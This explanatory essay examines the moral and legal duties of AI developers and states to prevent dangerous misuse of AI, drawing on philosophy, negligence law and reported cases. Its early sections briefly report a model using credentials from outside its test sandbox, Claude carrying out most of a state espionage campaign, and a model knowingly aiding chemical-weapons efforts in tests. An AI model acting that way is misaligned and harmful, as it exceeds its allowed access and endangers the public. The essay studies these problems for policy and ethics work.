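# Duties of AI developers and states to act against dangerous misuse of AI

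## What dangerous misuse is and what kinds of duty are at issue

Dangerous misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, a group or a state to cause grave harm, above all mass death or the failure of essential services such as hospitals, water and electricity. Most concern is about general-purpose models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies train the most capable models and sell access to them over the internet. Such a company may learn before the police do that a customer is planning an attack, and it can cut off the customer's access. A government may be able to order it to do so.

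Whether companies and governments must use these powers is partly a moral question, about what they ought to do, and partly a legal one, about what the law requires. What they actually do is a separate question, and the three answers can differ. A company may have a moral duty to warn the police about a customer even though no statute requires it to, and whether it does warn them may depend more on press coverage than on morality or law.

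### Misuse, accidents and crime

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. Dangerous misuse is the gravest part of malicious use. The harm must be both intended and severe.

In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, a doctor relies on a dose that a model has made up, and the patient dies. The same is true when an AI agent, a model that can run programs and log in to other systems by itself, takes a harmful step that no person authorised. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tests for such behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the test tasks can't be solved within the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude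 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. There is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

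Ordinary crime is deliberate, but its harms are of a familiar kind and size. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the supposed people were Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The boundary between ordinary crime and dangerous misuse is blurry, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Using it against a furniture shop would be ordinary crime, but using it against a hospital would be much worse, and the seller may not know which the buyer will attack.

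A model's importance to dangerous misuse depends on its uplift, which is how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with what is available without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. In an experiment, researchers can express uplift as the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people with only the internet. Anthropic uses the word somewhat differently in its case reports, to mean how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it. This is harder to establish because nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without AI.

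### Who can see misuse and who can stop it

A hosted model runs on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company. If a user asks such a model for help with a dangerous pathogen, six kinds of actor have some influence over what happens. The table lists them roughly in order of their control over the model.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model and decides how to release it | Requests and answers on its own service, unless a customer's contract bars it from keeping them | Can train the model to refuse, filter requests, ban the account or withhold the model |
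| Cloud host: rents out the computers on which the model runs | Accounts, payments and volume of use, but usually not content | Can cut off a customer's computing |
| Deployer: builds a product on someone else's model | Its own customers' conversations, and often who they are | Can close a customer's access to the product |
| User | Their own purpose, which nobody else sees directly | Their own conduct |
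| Home state: has jurisdiction over the developer | What developers report and what its investigators can compel | Can regulate the developer, and can prosecute users within its reach |
| Other states | What their intelligence services and foreign partners tell them | Can act against users on their own territory, protect their own people and press the home state |

The developer's tools for this are its safeguards: measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and account bans. They work, up to a point. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic traced the request to an intermediary platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer its models. It banned the accounts and told governments and other AI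 companies. The platform's operator was back within days, and was soon sending the requests that Claude refused to more permissive models. So the deployer was working against the developer, and no single company could see the whole of what the scientists were doing. (Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.)

A banned user also keeps whatever the model has already produced. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had test-fired one rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

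States have powers that companies lack, but they often depend on companies to know when to use them. Some are trying to become better informed. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes as the first of its kind, partly to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from Anthropic and OpenAI.

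Most of the table no longer applies if the model has open weights. A model's weights are its parameters, the numbers set by training, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. After that, the developer can neither monitor the model nor withdraw it. As Bengio and colleagues point out, open weights have large benefits for research and for people with few resources, but their safeguards are also easier to remove. One alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that this protects open-weight models of proteins effectively, although further training by someone else may undo it. With an open-weight model, the developer in the pathogen example has to act before release.

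### Kinds of duty

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as harm people. A positive duty is a duty to do something, such as rescue, warn or prevent. When the user asks about the pathogen, the developer has a negative duty not to supply instructions that would help kill people. Any duty to search its records for similar requests, close the user's account or call the police would be positive. People commonly consider negative duties stricter. For example, we must not push a stranger into a river, but it is debatable how much we must do to rescue a stranger who is drowning.

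A hosted model blurs the line between negative and positive duties. The developer has built a system that answers nearly everyone, including a user who intends harm, without any employee deciding to answer that user. One could describe this as the developer giving help, which breaches a negative duty, or as the developer failing to stop the user from helping himself, which breaches at most a positive duty. Enabling harm, meaning giving or leaving open the means by which another agent does harm, doesn't fit clearly into either category. The description matters because the burden of rescuing excuses a bystander who fails to rescue far more easily than the burden of refusing excuses a supplier.

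Moral duties rest on reasons that hold whether or not any authority recognises them. Legal duties exist only where a statute, a court's decision, a contract or international law creates them, and they differ from country to country. Suppose the model refuses a request and the user leaves. The developer may still have a moral reason to tell the police, but whether it has a legal duty to do so depends on where it is and what it knows. The Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada brought this issue to public attention. Both kinds of duty also differ from a prescriptive norm, which is a shared standard for what actors should do, because a standard can be widely shared and still be mistaken.

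Duties also differ in timing. A duty to prevent applies before a user logs in and covers testing the model for dangerous knowledge, building filters and deciding who gets access. A duty to respond applies once a dangerous request arrives or someone falls ill, and covers investigating, keeping records, warning those at risk and helping the authorities. These duties can fall on different actors. A developer is well placed to keep a user from getting dangerous instructions but can do almost nothing in an outbreak, when the response falls to states.

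Anyone carrying out these duties has poor information about what the user wants. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals. Such work can give early warning of a natural pandemic but can also produce the knowledge needed to start one. Anthropic's filters confined the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judges that their help was mostly clerical. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Refusing them all would have impeded a lot of harmless work.

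### How much help current models give

The best-documented case of AI use in a major cyberattack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude's output also included fabrications, such as credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

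Data theft does not kill people, so GTG-1002 falls short of dangerous misuse as defined above. It is relevant because a group that can break into a chemical manufacturer to copy files may be able to do worse once inside. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and its report contains no logs that outsiders could use to check the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, so its suggestion that other companies' models are probably being used in the same way is an inference. Ten months later, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

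Government tests also show rapid progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than that trend predicted. These results cover a narrow set of tasks, but AISI, unlike a developer, does not sell models. The newest figures again come from a developer. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 already published software flaws in Anthropic's own benchmark. Defenders also need to find flaws in order to fix them, and an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, said the model found flaws at roughly twice the rate of its predecessor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

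In biology, models were beating experts in written tests by early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners could use such answers to do practical laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off.

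Four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and could hardly have been with so few successes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. The other measures lean towards help. In growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of significance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, put the uplift at about 1.4-fold, with an interval (0.74 to 2.62) that includes no effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, cites these results as grounds for some confidence that there was no large effect in mid-2025. That seems right, though the claim is limited to that date.

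*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that the novices were held back by something other than a lack of hands-on skill, which no chatbot can pass on. In one of the core tasks, the original analysis counted 56 participants in the model group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them succeeded, which implied a success rate of 21% at the bench. Only 29 of the 56 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, often because the models had given them bad advice, so the rate could be as high as 41%. The paper also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The old trial is therefore now weak evidence that a new one would not find large uplift, though these findings do not show that it would.

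AISI had already found a much larger effect on a different outcome. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. Writing a feasible plan is different from carrying it out, so this result should not be confused with the fivefold uplift in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters there linked a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial, and nobody has observed that uplift.

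There is less evidence about misuse by trained scientists, and perhaps more reason to worry about it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, found that it exceeded all expert scores on written tests of biological knowledge. The testers thought that the model's caution probably limits what a novice can get from it, but that the model might still help an experienced person to plan. Many such tests no longer distinguish between models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think bear on real-world risk.

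In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which Anthropic had expert teams work with its November 2026 model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its second biology threshold, a level of capability at which the company's rules call for further measures.

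The public evidence on chemical weapons and toxins is thinner. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting, reports that Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others asked chatbots about ricin, a lethal poison, but that it is unclear whether the answers helped them. In the same article, Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says of AI-assisted work by established laboratories that AI amplifies expertise but does not remove the need for it. If so, the users who should worry developers most will look much like legitimate scientists. Anthropic designed its biology filters to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, and it says the filters allowed most of the work in its two toxin cases.

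## Why a developer may be responsible for what its users do

When someone kills with the help of an AI model, the killer is most to blame. The developer did not choose the victims and would usually have stopped the attack if it had known about it. But two arguments support the view that the developer must take precautions. One is about harm that it helps others to do, and the other is about harm that it could prevent. They often support the same precautions, but they apply to different people and allow different excuses.

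### An argument from harm and an argument from rescue

The argument from harm runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to supply others with the means of grave harm without taking due precautions.
2. A developer whose model gives substantial uplift supplies others with such means.
3. So the developer must take due precautions.

The premise about supplying means is hard to deny when the product is a weapon. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, observes that most of us expect arms makers to consider how a customer might misuse their products. We expect the same of firms that sell cleaning agents from which a buyer could make illegal drugs. Some makers answer that they do not intend the misuse. Douglas grants that the lack of intent may weaken their obligation to look into likely uses, but he does not think it removes the obligation.

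Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, reason similarly about AI developers. In their view, people are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they did foresee them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. The paper is about the use of civilian AI in armed conflict, which is easier to foresee than a rare act of terrorism. But a developer that tests its models for knowledge of weapons has evidently foreseen terrorism too.

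Whether a given developer supplies the means of grave harm is a factual question. *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons in small ways in some tests. This is well short of supplying a weapon, but a developer has to plan its precautions before it knows how much its next model will help. The argument therefore matters wherever there is a serious chance that the help will be substantial.

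The argument from rescue starts elsewhere:

1. Anyone who can prevent mass death at modest cost must do so.
2. A developer can often prevent mass death at modest cost, for example by closing an account or warning the police.
3. In those cases, the developer must do so.

Peter Singer gave the best-known defence of a duty of rescue in 1972. If we walk past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning, we ought to wade in, even though it will ruin our clothes. Singer's general principle is much more demanding: we should prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. Taken literally, it might require a developer to spend most of its revenue on prevention. The argument above needs only the modest duty illustrated by the pond example, which many of Singer's critics also accept. The victims do not have to be in front of us, either. In *Free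 Riders and Pious Sons*, Chan and Harris (2008) treat the duty of rescue as a duty to prevent harm to others, and argue from it that people should support medical research, which saves patients whom nobody can yet name.

The premise about what developers can do is weaker. Someone who passes a drowning child can see the danger, whereas a developer usually sees an ambiguous conversation, and most of the people it might report are harmless. The burden of acting includes the burden on them. "Often" may therefore be too strong, but the argument requires only some cases in which the evidence is good and the remedy places little burden on anyone.

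The argument from harm applies to the developer in particular, because the developer supplied the means, while the argument from rescue applies to anyone able to help, including a cloud host, a rival company, a state or a stranger who reads the plotter's posts. When a model refuses to help a plotter, the developer has supplied nothing, so it has no further duty under the argument from harm. It still has a reason to warn the police under the argument from rescue.

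They also differ in strictness. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) describes two ways in which a moral responsibility can be strict. People may be unable to justify breaching it by citing the burden on themselves, and those who breach it may have to make significant sacrifices to put things right. The responsibility based on harm is stricter in both ways. A developer cannot justify skipping safety tests because they are expensive, or at least not as easily as a bystander can justify declining an expensive rescue. If its model has already helped an attacker, it also has a greater duty than other companies to help repair the damage. Anthropic, for example, had more reason than its rivals to help limit the damage from the Yemeni group's rocket software.

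### Supplying the means of harm

How strict a duty the argument from harm supports depends on whether supplying a model counts as doing harm or merely allowing it. Most non-consequentialists consider doing harm worse. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains. They see no deep difference between the two arguments, because they think whoever can reduce the danger most easily should do so, and that will often be the developer.

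Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, in a 2016 book about global poverty, add enabling harm as a third category. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their view with three stories about a cart:

- **Push:** Sue pushes a cart down a hill, and it injures Bill at the bottom.
- **Stay Back:** The cart is already rolling, and Sue could put a rock in its way but does not.
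- **Remove:** A rock would have stopped the rolling cart, but Sue takes the rock away.

Barry and Øverland ask whether Sue's part in the injury was something she did, and whether a complete causal process runs from her action to Bill. In Push both are true, so she does harm. In Stay Back neither is, so she allows it. In Remove she has acted, but no complete process runs from her through the cart to Bill, so she enables harm. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it, because victims of harm that an agent does or enables would normally have been fine if the agent had not been there, while victims of harm that an agent allows would have suffered anyway.

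On this test, a developer whose hosted model helps a plotter is more than a bystander. It acted by training the model and putting it on sale, even though no employee decided to answer the plotter. The developer enables the harm rather than doing it, since the plotter still has to act. Barry considers knowingly providing the means of harm a particularly problematic way of contributing to it, as when a country sells arms to a dictatorship that uses them to terrorise its people.

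Other philosophers would classify enabling differently. Philippa Foot's view implies that Sue merely allows harm in Remove, because she did not start the cart rolling. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015) argues against treating enabling and allowing harm alike, partly because people sometimes act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. This dispute matters less for developers because the danger comes from their own product. Sue has nothing to do with the danger from the cart, but a developer that switches off its biology filter removes a barrier to something it made, and without the product there would be nothing for the filter to stop. So one could agree with Foot about Sue and still think that the developer does more than allow harm.

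The idea of a complete causal process raises a more serious difficulty. Barry and Øverland explain it through energy and momentum, which works for carts. Woollard objects that an online bank transfer or a new law can also be part of an unbroken sequence, and a model's answer seems closer to these than to a push. The difficulty grows when the model acts on its own. Suppose a plotter left most of an attack on a hospital to an AI agent, much as the GTG-1002 spies did with Claude. The model would take the steps closest to the deaths, so it would be harder to argue that the developer had only enabled those deaths.

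Ordinary judgements about enabling also depend on how the enabler behaved. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested what people think enablers owe in compensation. Participants treated enabling more like doing harm when the enabler was culpable, and more like allowing harm when the enabler was innocent. This is evidence of what people believe, not of what is right, but the pattern is sensible. A developer that knew its model was dangerous and skipped the filters has more in common with the attacker than does a developer whose carefully built filters failed.

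A developer may be responsible for deaths even though the plotter freely chose to kill. His choice can excuse the developer only if the developer could not reasonably have expected it. If a free choice always excused the supplier, a shopkeeper would bear no responsibility for selling a gun to a man who had just announced that he would shoot his wife. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), American tort law has a similar rule, under which an intervening act does not displace the original actor's liability if it falls within the risk that the actor created. The risk that a plotter will decide to misuse a model is the one that safeguards are meant to reduce.

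The objection shows that the developer's responsibility is smaller than the user's. Similarly, under Anthropic's guidance for Claude, parts of which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, Claude should consider whether it would cause a harm directly or by helping a human who does, though even being a distant cause is not good. Claude should also consider whether someone deceived it. A developer that took due precautions and believed a convincing lie may deserve no blame. However, the plotter's free choice is no objection to the argument from rescue, because a rescuer need not have caused the danger, so we should pull the child out of the pond even if somebody else pushed her in.

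### From the locksmith to the downloaded model

If a locksmith teaches an evening class in opening locks and one of her students later burgles a house, she has enabled the burglary, but few people would say she did wrong. Most students have lawful reasons to learn, the likely harm is limited, and she can see who is in the room. Due precaution probably requires little more than sending away a student who asks how to get into his neighbour's flat.

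Trusilo and Danks consider the objection that developers shouldn't be held responsible for what their users do, since nobody holds a hammer manufacturer responsible for what people do with hammers. They answer that AI is different because it can improve almost every other technology. This isn't quite enough, since electricity can too. The more important differences are that the worst use of a capable model could do far more harm than the worst use of a hammer, and that the developer of a hosted model can often see what its customers are doing.

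A chemist who publishes a way to make a compound that is both a useful pesticide and a deadly poison has less control than the locksmith. The chemist can neither choose who reads the paper nor take it back. Ethicists call such work dual-use research because others can use its results for harm as well as for good. *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) discusses an Australian team that altered a mild mousepox virus in the hope of making mice infertile. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The team published its results in 2001, which raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines in a similar way.

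Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are valuable, but special considerations about a particular kind of research can defeat it. Some scientists have gone further and claimed that they may decide what to study or publish without assessing how others will use it. Douglas calls this view scientific isolationism and argues that there is a presumption against it, since we don't excuse people who make other tools from considering how they will be used. Good intentions are not enough either. The doctrine of double effect, as *Gain-of-Function Research* explains it, permits an act with a foreseen but unintended bad effect only if the good effect outweighs the bad one. A chemist who wants only to make better pesticides therefore still has to consider whether others could use the work to poison people.

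Frida Kuhlau's dissertation on what scientists owe in such cases concludes that they should always consider the possible negative implications of their research, report activities of concern and sometimes limit the spread of results, according to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics in Uppsala. The chemist might publish the parts that help farmers and leave out a step that matters mainly to a poisoner. Developers face close equivalents of all three duties when they test models, refer users to the police and restrict access.

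The developer of a hosted model deals with users individually, as the locksmith does with students, and reaches more people than the chemist. Its model can take a plotter through a published method, answer his questions and correct his mistakes. The developer can also see the conversation and stop it halfway, which makes both arguments strong. If the plotter has stated his purpose, continuing to answer him is much like selling arms to the dictatorship.

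The decision is harder when the plotter says he is developing a vaccine. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse content that would give real help to someone seeking to kill many people, even if the person asking is probably a legitimate vaccine researcher. That seems unfair to a researcher who has done nothing wrong, but the developer is choosing how to treat everyone who sends such a request. If, hypothetically, one request in 100,000 comes from a plotter, a developer that answers a million of them will have helped about ten plotters. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) similarly recommends that safeguards for research on deceptive algorithms depend on what the research could enable rather than on what the researcher intends. Such a policy makes sense only when the possible harm is very great, so the locksmith should still teach her class even though one student in 100,000 might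 be a burglar.

Once a plotter is using a downloaded model, the developer, like the chemist, can neither see him nor cut him off. Under the argument from rescue, the developer then has almost no duty, because nobody has to do what they cannot do. But publishing a model's weights does not remove the developer's responsibility, just as someone who releases a boulder at the top of a hill is not excused by being unable to stop it halfway down. Under the argument from harm, a developer that can take no precautions after release must take them all beforehand.

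A developer also can't easily claim to be surprised by how its model is used. Trusilo and Danks describe a demonstration in which Palantir, a company that sells software to armed forces, built a battlefield assistant on an open model from EleutherAI. They know of no evidence that EleutherAI designed the model for conflict. They recommend that developers test models from several perspectives, put a digital watermark in the weights, and monitor and report uses in conflict. Once a model has been downloaded, the watermark might help investigators trace it after an attack, but developers have to rely mainly on testing before release. The argument from harm doesn't imply that developers should never publish models, just as it doesn't imply that chemists should never publish research. The benefits of open weights also count, and a model that would give little help to someone trying to cause mass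 death needs few precautions.

### If someone else would supply it anyway

The chemist and the developer may both object that holding back would change nothing, sometimes because the information is already public. If it is public in every relevant sense, the model gives no uplift and the argument from harm doesn't apply. But public information can still be hard to use. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) points out that language models can retrieve dangerous knowledge, explain it and apply it to a situation that the user describes. A textbook does none of this for a reader who doesn't know which page matters. In the virus-planning test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the people without AI had the internet and still did much worse than those with AI.

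At other times they mean that a rival would supply the same help. Barry answers this well with a case in which ten people independently dump waste in a river and fatally poison Sally, who lives downstream. The waste of any five would have killed her, so no single polluter made a difference. We would still scoff at a polluter who used this as an excuse. Barry holds each of them responsible because each belongs to the group that actually killed her.

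I find this convincing about the polluters, but it sits awkwardly with Barry and Øverland's own explanation of why enabling is worse than allowing.

According to that explanation, the victim would have been fine if the agent had not been there, but Sally would still have died if any one of the ten had been absent. If making a difference is part of what makes enabling harm so serious, a developer with many equally capable rivals has a somewhat weaker duty than one whose model is far ahead.

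The objection weakens the argument from rescue more, because that argument depends on being able to prevent deaths. If the plotter can get the same help elsewhere within the hour, refusing him rescues nobody. This does happen, as it did with the life-science platform that Anthropic banned. But refusal may still delay a plotter or leave him with a worse model, and a developer can still warn the police even if a rival has released a similar model. The excuse is also somewhat self-fulfilling, because if every developer supplies dangerous help in the belief that the others would, that belief becomes true. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, call the management of AI risks a collective action problem and conclude that governments need to set minimum standards. Rivals' releases limit what one company can achieve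 by withholding a model, but they also give it a reason to support rules that bind everyone.

### Too many hands

A locksmith gives her lesson alone, but many people contribute to a model's answer. Academics published the methods, the developer's staff trained the model, a cloud company ran it, and another company may have built the product that the plotter used. If the model was downloaded, a stranger may also have removed its safeguards. Each can point to the others, so it may seem that nobody in particular is responsible, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

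*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's proposal to hold every actor that is causally relevant to an outcome fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended. Without some limit, this would include a chemistry textbook's author. Floridi allows exceptions, and the natural test for them, which the paper raises, is whether the toolmaker could reasonably foresee the consequences and had enough power to prevent them. A developer that has tested its model for dangerous knowledge and can still decide whether to release it easily passes this test, while the textbook's author fails it.

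The developer also helps decide how much control others have. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that developers' choices, such as how much supervision an agent requires, can shift responsibility between developers and users. A company that sells an agent designed to run overnight without supervision can hardly blame the customer for not supervising it. Nor does a party's responsibility shrink because more people share it. Each of the ten polluters has a strict duty to compensate for Sally's death, regardless of what the other nine did.

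It is less clear whether a whole industry can be responsible. Holly Lawford-Smith, one of the critics Barry replies to, thinks a group can bear responsibility only if it has an internal structure and fairly sophisticated capacities. Barry disagrees. He thinks we can blame a loose group if each member could have made a small contribution towards preventing a famine and none did. An individual developer meets even Lawford-Smith's standard, because it has managers, procedures and the power to stop a release. The disagreement matters more when several companies each see a fragment of a plot and none of them shares it. On Barry's view, they have failed together, and because those who fail to help when it is easy may have to make greater sacrifices later, each company would then owe more than it did at the start.

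The involvement of many actors does affect how much each one owes. Small and medium-sized companies told Boulanin and his colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less equipped than the major AI companies to deal with them. A small firm that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model cannot be expected to test it for knowledge of pathogens. The developer that sells the firm the model knows this, so it has even more reason to do the testing itself.

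## How much care is enough, in reason and in law

A developer with a duty to take precautions against misuse must still decide which ones to take. It could always test for another month or block another class of questions, but it could eliminate the risk only by letting nobody use the model. Negligence law has long dealt with the same problem in other dangerous activities. It requires reasonable care, meaning the precautions a careful actor would take given the likelihood and gravity of the harm and the burden of preventing it. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets victims sue for compensation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers today.

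### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a plotter uses a hosted model to help him poison a town's water, and the widow of one victim sues the developer. She has to establish four things:

1. Duty: the developer owed care to people in her husband's position.
2. Breach: it took less than reasonable care.
3. Causation: her husband would not have died without the breach, and the connection between the two is close enough for the law to count.
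4. Damage: she suffered a kind of loss for which the law gives compensation.

Damage is easy to prove when people have died, but harder when an attack just costs people money, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If hackers used a model to black out a city, the families of hospital patients who died could sue, but a shop that lost a week's sales might not be able to.

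*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the British duty of care to *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning those whom their actions closely affect. This is hard to apply to the developer because the plotter did the poisoning. Still, under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows another person to misbehave. If the defendant was carrying on an ordinary business, though, judges should review such claims before they reach a jury. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid licence, even though they can foresee that some customers will drive badly. The Restatement recommends similar caution about claims against gun shops.

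Some people in the AI industry think that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls this indefensible, though he leaves open how far the liability should go. A judge could reasonably dismiss a claim about a model that helped a fraudster send emails faster and still let the widow's claim go ahead. A car dealer knows almost nothing about how a customer will drive, whereas the developer may have had the plotter's plan in its logs. (Whether it must then warn the police is a separate issue, which the Tumbler Ridge suits raise.)

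Language models complicate causation because their answers are partly random, so neither the developer nor the user may foresee exactly how a harm will come about, as *Acting with AI* (2026) points out. The legal scholar Anat Lior replies that courts can ask whether harm of that general kind was foreseeable. *Acting with AI* accepts that this test helps show that somebody owed care, but not that it settles how to divide the fault among several parties. Lior's reply concerns models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, but it seems even stronger for misuse, which developers already test for. Under a 2025 California law, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

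The widow may have more trouble showing that reasonable care would have saved her husband. If the developer skipped a filter but the plotter could have got the same help from a rival's model the same day, the developer will argue that the filter would not have prevented the death. Barry's example of the ten polluters suggests that this argument is a poor moral excuse, but it may still defeat her claim in court.

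She also needs evidence of a breach, and most of it is in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone if that behaviour was clearly flawed, for example because it would have been a serious crime for a human. His main examples are chatbots that encourage users to kill themselves. A model that kept helping a man after he said he wanted to poison a town would presumably qualify too, since a human helper would be an accomplice.

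### The Learned Hand test

To decide whether a precaution was reasonable, American lawyers often turn to a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge with nobody on board had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that this depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of preventing it. A precaution is due when

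B < P × L

The test works best when applied to one precaution at a time, comparing its cost with the expected harm it would prevent, not with all the harm that might occur. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that, under ideal conditions, a firm would keep adding precautions until the next one cost as much as the expected harm it would prevent.

In an invented example, a new model adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average, that is one extra death a year. If we value a life at $10 million, close to the figures American agencies use to assess safety rules, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the added risk prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. The developer should adopt it if it costs $2 million a year, but not if it costs $20 million.

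If the added probability is 1 in 10,000 instead, the same safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and is required at either price. A developer that had already halved the risk for $2 million would also be required to spend another $20 million to halve it again, because the second safeguard would prevent a further $25 million of expected harm.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, so the developer's costs are only part of the burden. Suppose the $2 million safeguard is a filter that wrongly blocks 40,000 requests a year from biologists, and each blocked request wastes $100 worth of time. The burden rises to $6 million, so the filter is no longer required at the lower probability, though it still easily passes the test at the higher one. The $100 estimate may be far too low if one of the biologists was working on a vaccine.

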